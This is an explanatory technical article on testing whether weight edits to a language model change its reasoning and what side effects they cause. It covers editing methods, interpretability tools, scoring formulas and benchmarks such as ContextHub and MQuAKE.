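# How to test whether a reasoning-level model edit worked and what else it changed

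## What is a reasoning-level edit?

A reasoning-level edit changes a language model's weights to alter how the model reasons, not only how it answers one question. The weights are numbers that the model learns in training and that stay fixed while it produces text. Retraining the model can change them, but it is slow and expensive. Since about 2021, researchers have developed methods that adjust a small part of the weights directly. Most of this work concerns single facts, such as a country's official language. A reasoning-level edit instead targets either a kind of inference, wherever it occurs, or a whole chain of steps that a changed fact should affect.

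*Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "reasoning editing" for changing one pattern of inference while leaving the model's factual knowledge and other inferences alone. Its main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial models of 2026. Fact editing has been studied for longer and its tests are better established, so much of what is known about checking an edit comes from that work, and applying it to reasoning takes some care.

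### A fact, a chain and a rule

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) edit a model so that it gives the citizenship of Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player, as the United Kingdom. This is a fact-level edit because it gives one subject a new object for one relation. The new fact is false, as in many editing experiments. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who also replace correct formulas with false ones in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that a right answer then has to come from the edit and not from what the model knew before.

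We can then ask the edited model for the capital of the country that Mathews was a citizen of. The model has to find the country, called the bridge entity, and then its capital. The answer should change from Washington to London because the edit changed his country from the United States to the United Kingdom, even though it didn't change any facts about capitals. Yao and colleagues found that edited models can answer the citizenship question correctly and still complete this one with "Washington D.C." An edit that is meant to get both steps right counts as reasoning-level, even though it starts from a plain fact.

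A reasoning-level edit changes a rule of inference and adds no new fact about the world. In a medical example from Lei and colleagues, a model may correctly state that a brain aneurysm will show up on a CT scan as bleeding or swelling, yet conclude from a scan without bleeding that the patient has no aneurysm, even though the scan could show swelling. The model has inferred "not A" from "A implies B or C" and "not B", when A remains open. This abstract form of the inference is called a reasoning pattern, and an edit to it should work as well for car engines as for aneurysms. The edit should also leave other patterns unchanged. If the scan shows neither bleeding nor swelling, "not A" does follow, and a model that has merely learned to withhold "not A" will now get that case wrong.

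Formulas fall between facts and rules of inference, because a formula is partly something to recall and partly a procedure to apply. Wang and colleagues, for example, change the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b), and they test each such rule as a formula, as a description in words and as a worked instance. For 16 and 9, the edited rule gives 5 instead of 12. A model could recite the new formula and still compute 12, so an edit to a formula is reasoning-level to the extent that its purpose is to change the computation.

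### How information moves through a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA3-8B. Each layer takes the vector at a given token as it stands and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. In symbols,

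$$R_l = R_{l-1} + \sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $A_{l,j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head, and $M_l$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention heads move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. In a prompt that requires a chain of reasoning, such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", the model predicts the next word from the vector at the final "is". Anything the model has computed about Mathews at earlier tokens can affect that prediction only if attention heads move it to the final "is".

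An MLP processes each token's vector separately. It is widely thought to act as a kind of memory, in which one vector (a key, which might represent "Eddie Mathews") retrieves another (a value, which contains information about him). Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress in understanding them. That omission is a limitation here, because several of the main editing methods modify MLPs.

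After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from those with high scores, appends it to the text, and runs again. Within one run, the layers run in a fixed order, so changing the weights of layer 5 cannot affect anything layer 4 computes. The change helps a later step only if layer 5's output is still in the stream, in a usable form, when that step runs.

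A given task seems to depend mostly on a small subset of the model's components and connections, called a circuit. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated GPT-2 Medium as a graph, with its heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. To find a circuit, they set the contribution of one edge to zero, measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, removed the edge if the fall was below a threshold, and then moved to the next edge. With less than 10% of the graph left, the model kept over 70% of its performance, measured by whether the right word was among its ten most likely predictions. Random subgraphs of the same size scored zero on held-out facts.

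The circuits varied widely around that average. The one for capital cities recovered all the answers used to find it, while the one for the colour of a fruit's inside recovered only a fifth. The result also depends on the threshold and the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically claim to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one. So "the circuit for X" is better understood as "a circuit that someone found for X, on these prompts".

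### Reading an internal state and replacing it

The logit lens is one of two tools for looking inside a model that are often used in tests of edits. Proposed in 2020 by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, it applies the unembedding step, which normally follows the last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This produces a ranked list of tokens that shows roughly what the model would output next if it stopped at that layer. Applying the lens at successive layers can show an answer rising in the ranking.

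These readings can mislead. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model does use may never appear near the top of the list. In some models, the early readings are nearly useless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token itself in more than half the layers.

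Unlike the logit lens, which only observes internal states, activation patching changes them, so it can test whether the model uses what they contain. It takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, the vectors inside the network. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with the saved one from the same layer and a matching token. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information to decide the answer. Experimenters usually repeat this across all the layers and many pairs of prompts. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for the state at "Tower" in layer 20, yet copying that state into the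 Colosseum run was enough to make the model answer "Paris".

A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that process the language.

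The direction of copying also matters, because the two directions can give different results. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If an answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, and a tester who tried only that would miss both. If either component is enough without the other, disrupting one alone has no effect. Transformers do contain such backups, attention heads that take over when another head fails, so a tester who disrupts one component and sees no effect has not shown that the component is irrelevant.

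### The editors

Four editing methods recur in the experiments. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. It learns a correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to train. ROME computes a rank-one change to the matrix of a single MLP layer, so that the key for a subject such as "Eddie Mathews" retrieves a new value. MEMIT extends this to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a null-space constraint, which allows only changes that leave a matrix's output the same for a sample of knowledge worth preserving.

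All of these methods alter the model's weights. *CRANE* (2026), a study of editing in models that handle images and write out their reasoning, distinguishes them from methods that send certain questions to an external store or put the new information into the prompt. The latter can change what a user sees, but they leave the weights that produced the old inference unchanged, so they fall outside the definition used here.

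### Four claims about one edit

The claim that an edit worked can mean that the answer changed, that the change generalises, that the intended computation changed, or that nothing else changed. Lei and colleagues include three of these in their definition of the task. Edit success means that the model gives the wanted answer on the examples used for the edit, generality means that it does so on other instances of the same pattern, and locality means that the answers it already had right stay the same. All three requirements concern answers, and a model could meet them through a computation that nobody intended, so the claim that the intended computation changed needs separate evidence.

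Suppose an edited model completes "Eddie Mathews is a citizen of" with "the United Kingdom". A test that used only this prompt would record a success because the answer has changed.

The same model may still answer "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of Mathews's country, in which case the change has not generalised to the chain. On this question, Yao and colleagues got "Moscow" from a model edited with MEMIT, "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit and "not known" after LoRA. Only their own method, CaKE, which applies LoRA to made-up tasks that require the new fact as an intermediate step, produced "London". A single question is not enough to show that the model completed half the chain when it answered "Moscow", a capital of the wrong country, or "Birmingham", a city in the right country.

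The intended computation may not have changed either. The edit should make the model represent Mathews's country as the United Kingdom and use that in later steps. It could instead make the words "United Kingdom" very likely after a prompt about Mathews's citizenship, and change little else. In their 2024 work on knowledge circuits, Yao and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-2 when they compared two ways of editing a fact. After a ROME edit, the new information entered mainly at the edited layer, and attention heads then carried it to the last token. After fine-tuning, the new token itself dominated the predictions that followed, though the visible answer can be the same in both cases.

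An answer of "London" would not settle the matter either, since a model can memorise the answer to a two-step question without taking either step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a check for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the question of which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. The same check for Mathews would replace the edited model's representation of the United Kingdom with that of Japan. If the model still answered "London", we would have good reason to suspect that it had memorised the answer.

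The edit may also have done damage elsewhere. The model might now call Mathews's teammate Hank Aaron British too, or be worse at arithmetic, and questions about Mathews wouldn't reveal either problem. In the *CaKE* experiments, fact edits with ROME lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of grade-school maths problems from 82 to 72. An edit that had no effect would pass a check for such damage.

It is not always obvious which changes are unintended. If an edit makes Mathews British, the capital of his country has to become London, and a tester should require that change. His birthplace should presumably stay the same, though the language on his passport is debatable. The distinction is easier to draw for rules of inference. Lei and colleagues define a reasoning pattern by a template with placeholders, so an argument either fits the template or does not. For example, the inference from a scan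 with neither bleeding nor swelling clearly does not fit the pattern that the aneurysm edit is supposed to correct.

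## How are success, generality and locality scored?

A template determines whether an argument belongs to a pattern, so a tester can produce new instances of an edited pattern, know the right answer to each, and score the model by counting its correct answers. Lei and colleagues base their scores on this idea. They work in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements combined using "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", whatever the statements are about.

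### Patterns, instances and three requirements

Each question has premises $P$, which the model should take as true, and a goal $G$, a statement it must judge from those premises. The answer is True if the premises entail the goal, meaning the goal holds in every situation where all the premises hold. It is False if the premises entail the goal's negation, and N/A if they entail neither.

A reasoning pattern is a pair $\pi = (P(\hat X), G(\hat X))$ of premises and a goal, where $\hat X$ is the set of placeholders. A substitution $\sigma$ replaces each placeholder with a concrete statement, which gives an instance $\pi_\sigma$. For example, a pattern can have the premises "if A or B, then C" and "C is false", with B as the goal. Suppose A is strong uplift of the land, B is powerful erosion and C is tall, steep mountains. The premises then state that uplift or erosion gives an area tall mountains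 and that this area has none, and the model must determine whether erosion shaped the land. The answer is False, because erosion would have produced mountains. The answer is still False if nonsense words replace the geological terms.

To edit the model, the tester needs a revision set: $N$ questions, each with the answer $y^*$ that the model should give from now on. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with its original weights and $f_{\theta'}$ for the edited model. In these terms, reasoning editing is the search for weights $\theta'$ that meet the three requirements of Lei and colleagues:

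- **Edit success:** $f_{\theta'}(P^{(i)}, G^{(i)}) = y^{*(i)}$ for every question $i$ in the revision set.
- **Generality:** $f_{\theta'}(\pi^{(i)}_\sigma) = y^{*(i)}$ for every substitution $\sigma$ into the pattern behind question $i$.
- **Locality:** $f_{\theta'}(P, G) = f_\theta(P, G)$ for every question that the original model answered correctly.

No real edit meets all three in full, so the experiments measure how close each one comes. Each edit uses a single instance. The editor trains the model on that instance for ten steps, and the tester then puts other questions to it. With $S_i$ for the set of instances of pattern $i$, the generality score is

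$$\text{Generality} = \frac{1}{\sum_i |S_i|} \sum_i \sum_{s \in S_i} \frac{1}{|S_i| - 1} \sum_{q \in S_i \setminus \{s\}} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta^{(i,s)}}(q) = y^*(q)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the instance used for the edit, $\theta^{(i,s)}$ denotes the weights after that edit, and $q$ runs over the other instances of the same pattern. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inner sum divided by $|S_i| - 1$ is the share of the other instances that the model gets right after one edit, and the outer sums average this share over all the edits.

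The locality score has the same outer part, but the questions come from the other patterns:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{\sum_i |S_i|} \sum_i \sum_{s \in S_i} \frac{1}{|\Pi| - 1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{|S_j|} \sum_{q \in S_j} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta^{(i,s)}}(q) = y^*(q)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all patterns. After an edit to pattern $i$, the tester works out the model's score on each other pattern $j$ and averages the results. To save computation, Lei and colleagues put only a small random sample of each $S_j$ to the model.

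Fact editing has scores with nearly the same names, but they measure something narrower. In the usual scheme, which *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) summarises, generalisation means that the model still gives the new fact when the question is paraphrased. By contrast, another instance of a reasoning pattern may have no content words in common with the one used for the edit. A third test, which Wang and colleagues apply to formulas, keeps the rule and changes only its form. Generality scores from these different schemes can't be compared.

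As printed, the outer sums run over every instance, including those that the unedited model already answers correctly. Editing a pattern that the model has already mastered can barely improve its score, which lowers the average gain. Separate scores for the patterns that the model got wrong before editing would show more directly whether edits repair them.

### The test bed

The questions come from ContextHub, a benchmark that Hua, Zhu and colleagues built in *Disentangling Logic* (2025) to separate a model's logic from its handling of context. A program generates each template as a tree. In a deductive template, the leaves are the given premises, the nodes above them are intermediate conclusions, and the root is the result. In an abductive template, the model works backwards from an observed result to the status of a premise, as in the mountain example.

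Difficulty rises with the depth of the tree, from two at level 1 to five at level 4. The mountain question is at level 1. One level-2 template, with letters in place of its nonsense words, has the premises "if A or B, then C", "if not D, then E", "if E or C, then F" and "F is false". The model has to find the status of D. Since F is false, E must be false. If D were false, E would be true, so D is true.

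Level 1 has ten deductive and six abductive templates, the most that a tree of that depth allows, and each higher level has 40 of each kind. The language model Claude 3 Opus turned each template into ordinary text in eleven subject areas based on Wikipedia's categories, such as health, technology and religion. A twelfth, abstract version uses strings such as "vxkgr". Hua and colleagues left out history because a model might know the answer without reasoning. They aimed for equal numbers of the three answers and made five instances per template and area.

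Each template therefore has 60 instances. After an edit to one of them, the generality score comes from the other 59, of which 55 are from other areas. This is a demanding test, because the subject alone can change whether a model answers correctly. At level 1, unedited LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 100 on the abstract questions and 74 on those about culture. An average over all areas could hide that an edit carries over only to similar subjects, so reporting the areas separately would help.

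In a sample of 220 questions per level, human checkers found that all the questions at levels 1 to 3 matched their template, but about 5% failed a check against real-world facts. A model might get some of these wrong because it relies on what it knows, and repairing its logic would not fix those errors.

It is also not certain what the levels mean in the editing experiments. Lei and colleagues use three levels, with 360, 600 and 2,880 questions. In the first version of the benchmark paper, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give 360 as the number of abductive questions at level 1. They label the 600 questions "level 2", but that number matches the ten deductive templates of level 1, with 60 instances each. If the editing experiments used the same groups, their first two levels differ in the direction of reasoning (abductive or deductive) rather than its depth, and all the level 1 results come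 from six abductive patterns.

### What ordinary editors achieve

Lei and colleagues tested LoRA, ROME and AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-3B. They told the model to answer only with True, False or N/A, so the scores measure answers given without written reasoning. For the unedited model, generality is its accuracy. The last column of this table is derived from the generality scores.

| Level | Model | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Share of remaining errors removed |
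|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unedited | 60.7 | – | – |
| 1 | LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 8% |
| 1 | ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 18% |
| 1 | AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 18% |
| 2 | Unedited | 53.2 | – | – |
| 2 | LoRA | 58.4 | 91.5 | 11% |
| 2 | ROME | 61.3 | 93.1 | 17% |
| 2 | AlphaEdit | 58.8 | 93.3 | 12% |
| 3 | Unedited | 45.1 | – | – |
| 3 | LoRA | 50.1 | 92.3 | 9% |
| 3 | ROME | 51.5 | 94.6 | 12% |
| 3 | AlphaEdit | 54.2 | 92.2 | 17% |

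A generality of 63.8% sounds as if the LoRA edit carried over to most new instances. But the model already had 60.7% before anyone edited it. The share of remaining errors removed takes this starting point into account:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}}{100 - G_{\text{before}}}.$$

The unedited model gets 39.3% of level 1 questions wrong. LoRA lowers that error rate by 3.1 percentage points, a reduction of about 8%, and ROME lowers it by 7.1 points, or about 18%. Either method therefore leaves more than four fifths of the errors on the edited pattern.

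The share of errors removed also makes levels easier to compare. AlphaEdit removed about twice as large a share at level 3 as LoRA did at level 1, even though its score was lower (54.2% against 63.8%). These are net figures, so an edit that repaired ten answers and spoiled three would show the same gain as one that repaired seven and spoiled none.

Some differences are too small to mean much. Lei and colleagues report a spread of 2.3 points around the unedited score at level 1 and 2.9 around LoRA's, so a gain of 3.1 points is barely distinguishable from no gain. The editors' ranking also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-1B, a smaller model that starts at 47.1% on level 1, LoRA reached 64.8%, ROME 57.3% and AlphaEdit 69.4%. LoRA removed about a third of the errors and ROME about a fifth, whereas on Qwen ROME removed more than LoRA. Locality on Gemma was about 76% for all three editors.

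Most methods scored about equally well on edit success, which is measured on the instances used for the edits, but ROME scored much worse. Lei and colleagues attribute this to ROME changing only MLPs in the middle layers, while reasoning depends on many parts of the model. That may well be right, but it does not explain why ROME improves other instances as much as AlphaEdit does when it often fails on the edited instances themselves. ROME may move the model's answers in some general direction, which would help on many questions without teaching the inference.

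### The trade-off between generality and locality

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lei and colleagues repeated simple fine-tuning edits with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002 and found that generality rose with the rate while locality fell. A small change may fix little beyond the one example. Larger changes reach more instances of the pattern, but they also affect more of everything else that depends on the same weights.

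So a single pair of scores describes one setting of an editor, not the editor itself. For the comparison above, Lei and colleagues chose the "optimal" learning rate for each method between 0.00005 and 0.0002. Choosing for generality would usually lead to a higher rate than choosing for locality. If one editor has higher generality and another has higher locality, the difference might disappear at another learning rate. A fairer comparison would plot both scores over a range of rates and check which editor has higher generality at equal locality.

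A generality score can be misleading without a locality score, as BIMT shows. BIMT trains the model to keep its functions in separate parts before LoRA makes the edit. At level 1, its generality was 72.2%, higher than that of any ordinary editor, but its locality was only 61.5%. A method can score well on both, however. REdit, which Lei and colleagues designed to reshape the model's circuits before the edit, reached 74.1% generality and 94.3% locality.

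### One right answer for every instance

All instances of a template have the same right answer because substitution changes the content but not the logic. The answer to all 60 versions of the mountain question, for example, is False. When an editor trains the model on one version, it trains the model both to reason correctly about this pattern and to answer "False" to questions in this format. If the model learns only a mild preference for "False", its generality score goes up even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

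Such preferences are common. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put yes-or-no logic questions to 29 models, with written reasoning turned off or kept low where possible. Most models favoured one answer whatever the logic. Qwen3-0.6B got 54.8% right by nearly always answering "Yes", though the score alone could be mistaken for a weak grasp of the subject. On plainly worded questions, it was right 99.7% of the time when the inference was valid and 3% of the time when it was not. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) found that when a third option is available, models often choose "Unknown" and "True".

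Training can also create a preference that carries over to other tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), models trained to classify reviews from the online shop Flipkart leaned towards "negative" on film reviews from IMDB, and more strongly when 50% of the training reviews were negative than when about 20% were. Those models had ordinary fine-tuning on many examples, but fact editing has a similar problem. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested edited versions of GPT-J on multi-hop questions to which the answer introduced by the edit was usually not a possible answer. For example, if an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, "Steve Jobs" still cannot be the college that the founder attended. After ROME edits, the model gave the introduced answer an average probability of 41% on these questions.

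The locality score helps detect an edit that merely makes the model favour "False". A model that always answered "False" would have perfect generality on the mountain pattern, but on other patterns it would keep only the correct answers that were "False", about a third of them if the labels are balanced. Localities of 85% and more rule this out, but they do not rule out a mild preference for "False". At level 1, LoRA lost about 15% of the correct answers on other patterns. If all these losses fell on questions whose correct answer was not "False", the model lost about 23% of its correct answers to those questions. A modest shift towards "False" could produce that loss together with a 3-point gain on the edited pattern. A real but clumsy correction could produce the same results, so the averages cannot distinguish between the two.

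A label-matched control would help show whether an edit taught the model the pattern or only a preference for one answer. The tester splits questions from other patterns by whether they have the same right answer as the edited pattern. Suppose an edit that trains the answer "False" raises accuracy on its own pattern from 60% to 68%. If accuracy on other patterns whose answer is "False" rises from 60% to 67%, only one of the eight points is specific to the edited pattern. If it stays at 60%, all eight are. A fall in accuracy on patterns whose answer is "True" or "N/A" would be a further sign of a preference for "False". The experiment already tests every edited model on questions from other patterns, so this control needs no new edits. It does need several control patterns, because a pattern that shares a step with the edited one might improve for a legitimate reason.

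Another control keeps the premises and changes the goal so that the right answer flips. In the mountain example, the tester can ask for the status of "erosion did not shape the land", for which the answer is True. A model that has learned the inference should get both versions right, while one that has learned to favour "False" should do worse on the new version. Hasan and colleagues use such pairs, for instance "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?". They measure accuracy separately on questions where "Yes" is right and questions where "No" is right, and call the lower of the two the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

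However, the flipped question needs careful wording. When Hasan and colleagues negated a question with "incorrect" or "invalid", the models answered correctly 52.3% of the time, but only 33.6% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement. A tester should therefore ask the unedited model the same flipped questions and compare the results. Otherwise, the tester may blame the edit for trouble with negation that the model already had.

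ContextHub's own score is also harder to inflate with a constant answer. Hua and colleagues compute an F1 score for each of the three labels and average them. Each F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that label with the share of that label's questions it identifies correctly. On a balanced set, a model that always says "False" has an accuracy of 33% but an average F1 of about 17%. The average F1 can't replace the generality score, because the questions within a single pattern all have the same label.

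Two of the other tests by Lei and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. In TemplateGSM, a set of school maths problems, the answer changes with the numbers in the question, so there is no common label to favour. All the methods did worse there than on logic, and ROME and AlphaEdit improved generality only a little. The other test uses multiple-choice questions about dates. Qwen2.5-3B started at 41.5% and reached 44.2% with LoRA, 49.5% with ROME and 50.8% with AlphaEdit, eliminating 5%, 14% and 16% of its original errors. If the right date appears under different letters in different instances, a preference for one letter cannot explain these gains. The answers may still have something else in common, though. In one template, the model has to give the date after Christmas Eve of some year, and the answer is always 25 December.

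### What the locality score counts

The definition of locality doesn't match the printed formula. The definition covers only the questions that the original model answered correctly, and those answers should stay the same. The formula counts all correct answers on the other patterns, whether or not the original model got them right.

The published numbers fit the definition, so the reported locality is almost certainly the share of previously correct answers that the model kept. Under the printed formula, the unedited model would also have a locality, equal to its accuracy averaged over the patterns (about 60.7% at level 1), yet Lei and colleagues enter "N/A" for it. The formula would also imply a very strange result at level 3, where a ROME edit to one pattern would have raised accuracy on all the others from about 45% to 94.6%, while the edited pattern itself reached only 51.5%.

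On that reading, LoRA's 84.9% at level 1 means that the model got about 61 of every 100 questions right before the edit, and still got about 52 of those right afterward, losing about 9. The score excludes the 39 or so questions it got wrong before the edit, so the model may have improved on some of them without changing its locality score.

The choice between the two versions matters because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose that before an edit, a model answers 60 of 100 questions on other patterns correctly. The edit makes 10 of these answers wrong and corrects 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 60%, so the printed formula would show no damage. But the model kept only 50 of its 60 correct answers, a locality of 83%, and 20 of its 100 answers changed between right and wrong.

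This kind of cancellation does happen, at least when the questions change and the weights do not. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, altered logic problems by swapping operators, such as "or" for "and", in ways that left the right answer the same. On one set of problems, the accuracy of Gemma3-27B hardly moved, from 81.2% to 82.1% after one change and the same after two, while individual answers kept switching in both directions. To measure this, they use the flip rate,

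$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{I \to C} + n_{C \to I}}{n},$$

where $n_{I \to C}$ is the number of answers that went from incorrect to correct, $n_{C \to I}$ is the number that went the other way, and $n$ is the number of questions. In the example with 100 questions, it is 20%.

The flip rate treats a repair and a loss alike, so for an edit it is better to report the two counts separately. With three possible answers, these counts still miss changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from "True" to "N/A" when the right answer is "False". Only a direct comparison of the old and new answers would detect such changes. This comparison doesn't require the right answers, so a tester can also run it on questions whose answers are unknown.

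## Does the edit hold in longer chains of reasoning?

The generality score puts new content into a fixed template, so each question tests only the edited inference. In ordinary use, an inference is often one step among several, and the model needs its conclusion for the next step. To test whether the edit holds in a chain, experimenters edit one step and ask questions in which that step comes first, in the middle or last. Nearly all the evidence comes from edits to single facts.

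An edited fact can be the first, middle or last step in a chain of reasoning. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" with Spain, the model must first work out which building is the tallest, so the new fact is the last step. If we ask for the capital of the country where the Burj Khalifa stands, the new fact is the first step and the answer is Madrid. If we ask for the capital of the country with the world's tallest building, the new fact is the middle step.

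### Wording, content, position and length

An edit can generalise in at least four ways:

| What is new | After an edit to a fact | After an edit to a rule of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Where would a visitor find the Burj Khalifa?" | The same puzzle about mountains, phrased differently |
| Content | Does not apply, since the fact concerns one building | The same inference about car engines |
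| Position | The building's country is the first, middle or last step | The conclusion is a premise for another inference |
| Length | Three or four steps instead of two | Three or four inferences instead of two |

A model can answer reworded questions about an edited fact and still fail to reason from it. When He and colleagues used ROME to edit layer 5 of GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, it correctly answered 92.5% of reworded questions about the new facts but only 28.3% of the two-step questions that began with those facts.

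A model has more chances to fail on a longer chain, even if the edit is perfect. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it completes 81% of two-step chains and 66% of four-step chains. A fair test therefore compares the edited model with the unedited one on chains of the same length. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) makes this easier by scoring two-, three- and four-step chains separately.

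### How MQuAKE builds its questions

Most of these experiments use MQuAKE. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built it from chains of two to four facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Within a chain, the object of one fact is the subject of the next. They limited the chains to 37 common relations and well-known entities, and dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall. They had a version of GPT-3.5 write three questions for each chain. They then replaced the objects of one or more facts at random, followed the new chain to its end, and kept the case only if the final answer had changed.

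In one case, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, Pixar and Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The chain should now run from WALL-E to James Watt, the University of Glasgow and Beijing. To follow it, the model must know that the University of Glasgow employed James Watt, an unedited fact that the original question didn't require. Zhong and colleagues checked that GPT-J could recall such facts, but a tester using another model has to check again.

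The full dataset has 9,218 cases, and most experiments use a subset of 3,000. A case counts as correct if the model answers any one of its three questions correctly, so the score is more generous than accuracy on a single question. In the original experiments, GPT-J edited with ROME recalled every separate fact in 84.6% of cases but answered the whole question in only 7.4%. Before the edits, it answered 40.5% with the original facts.

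RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), tests six kinds of consequence of an edit, two of which involve two-step questions. One kind goes through the edit's new object to a fact already stored in the model, and the other reaches the edited fact through another subject. RippleEdits covers only single edits and chains of at most two steps.

MQuAKE also has faults that affect its scores. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three questions leave out part of the chain. One case is meant to test the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but its questions are only about Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer should not change that answer, so a perfectly edited model would fail. Cases can also conflict when a tester puts all their edits into one model, because 998 of the 3,000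 then contain a step that another case has changed. Editing one case at a time avoids these conflicts but does not fix the missing steps.

### How a model takes two steps

Why can a model recall a new fact and still fail to use it? In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues looked for an explanation in how unedited models answer two-step questions. For "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", they describe three stages:

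1. In the early layers, the model works out the bridge entity, France, at the last token of the phrase that describes it ("the country where the Eiffel Tower is located").
2. In the middle layers, attention heads move France to the last token of the whole prompt, where information about the second relation, "official currency", also arrives.
3. In later layers, the model combines the two at that last token and looks up the currency.

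To find these stages, they copied internal states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe an entity, and checked which entity it described. Among questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the bridge entity, such as France, first appeared at the end of the descriptive phrase around layer 6 of 32, on average. It appeared at the last token around layer 13, and the final answer appeared around layer 19. These averages cover only the cases where the method detected something. It found the bridge entity at the end of the phrase in just 63% of the correctly answered questions.

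Activation patching gives stronger evidence that the model uses these states. Yao and colleagues replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China, which should change the answer to "Renminbi". Such replacements worked in 85% of cases on Llama-3-8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, such as "official currency" with "capital", worked in only about 55% of cases on either model. The second lookup therefore seems to depend on the bridge entity at that position. The relation may be spread over several states or reach the lookup by another route.

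Yao and colleagues then examined questions that the models got wrong even though they knew both facts. In some of these, the model could take the same second step when the question started from a different subject. In these cases, the bridge entity was detectable at Llama-3-8B's last token 60% of the time, but the right final answer was detectable there only 23% of the time. They suggest that the signal was too weak to trigger the second lookup. Back-patching, which feeds a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, helped most in these cases.

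In the other cases, the model failed to take the second step from any subject. The bridge entity then appeared at the last token in only 18% of questions, on average around layer 21, which is probably too late for the lookup. The model seems to have failed to route the entity to the last token, and copying the state there directly from the descriptive phrase usually helped more than back-patching. Routing may not be the only problem, because the bridge entity was also found less often at the end of the phrase itself, in 49% of these cases compared with 63% of the correctly answered ones.

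### Why the edited layer matters

This circuit suggests why an edit to one layer can work in one position and fail in another. In the *CaKE* experiments, ROME changed layer 5, and the change takes effect when that layer receives the key for the edited subject. Suppose an edit makes Chicago the capital of the United States. If the prompt names the United States, layer 5 receives the key and the model can answer "Chicago". If the prompt asks for the capital of Eddie Mathews's country, the model must first infer "United States". Layer 5 has usually run by then, and later layers retrieve the old capital.

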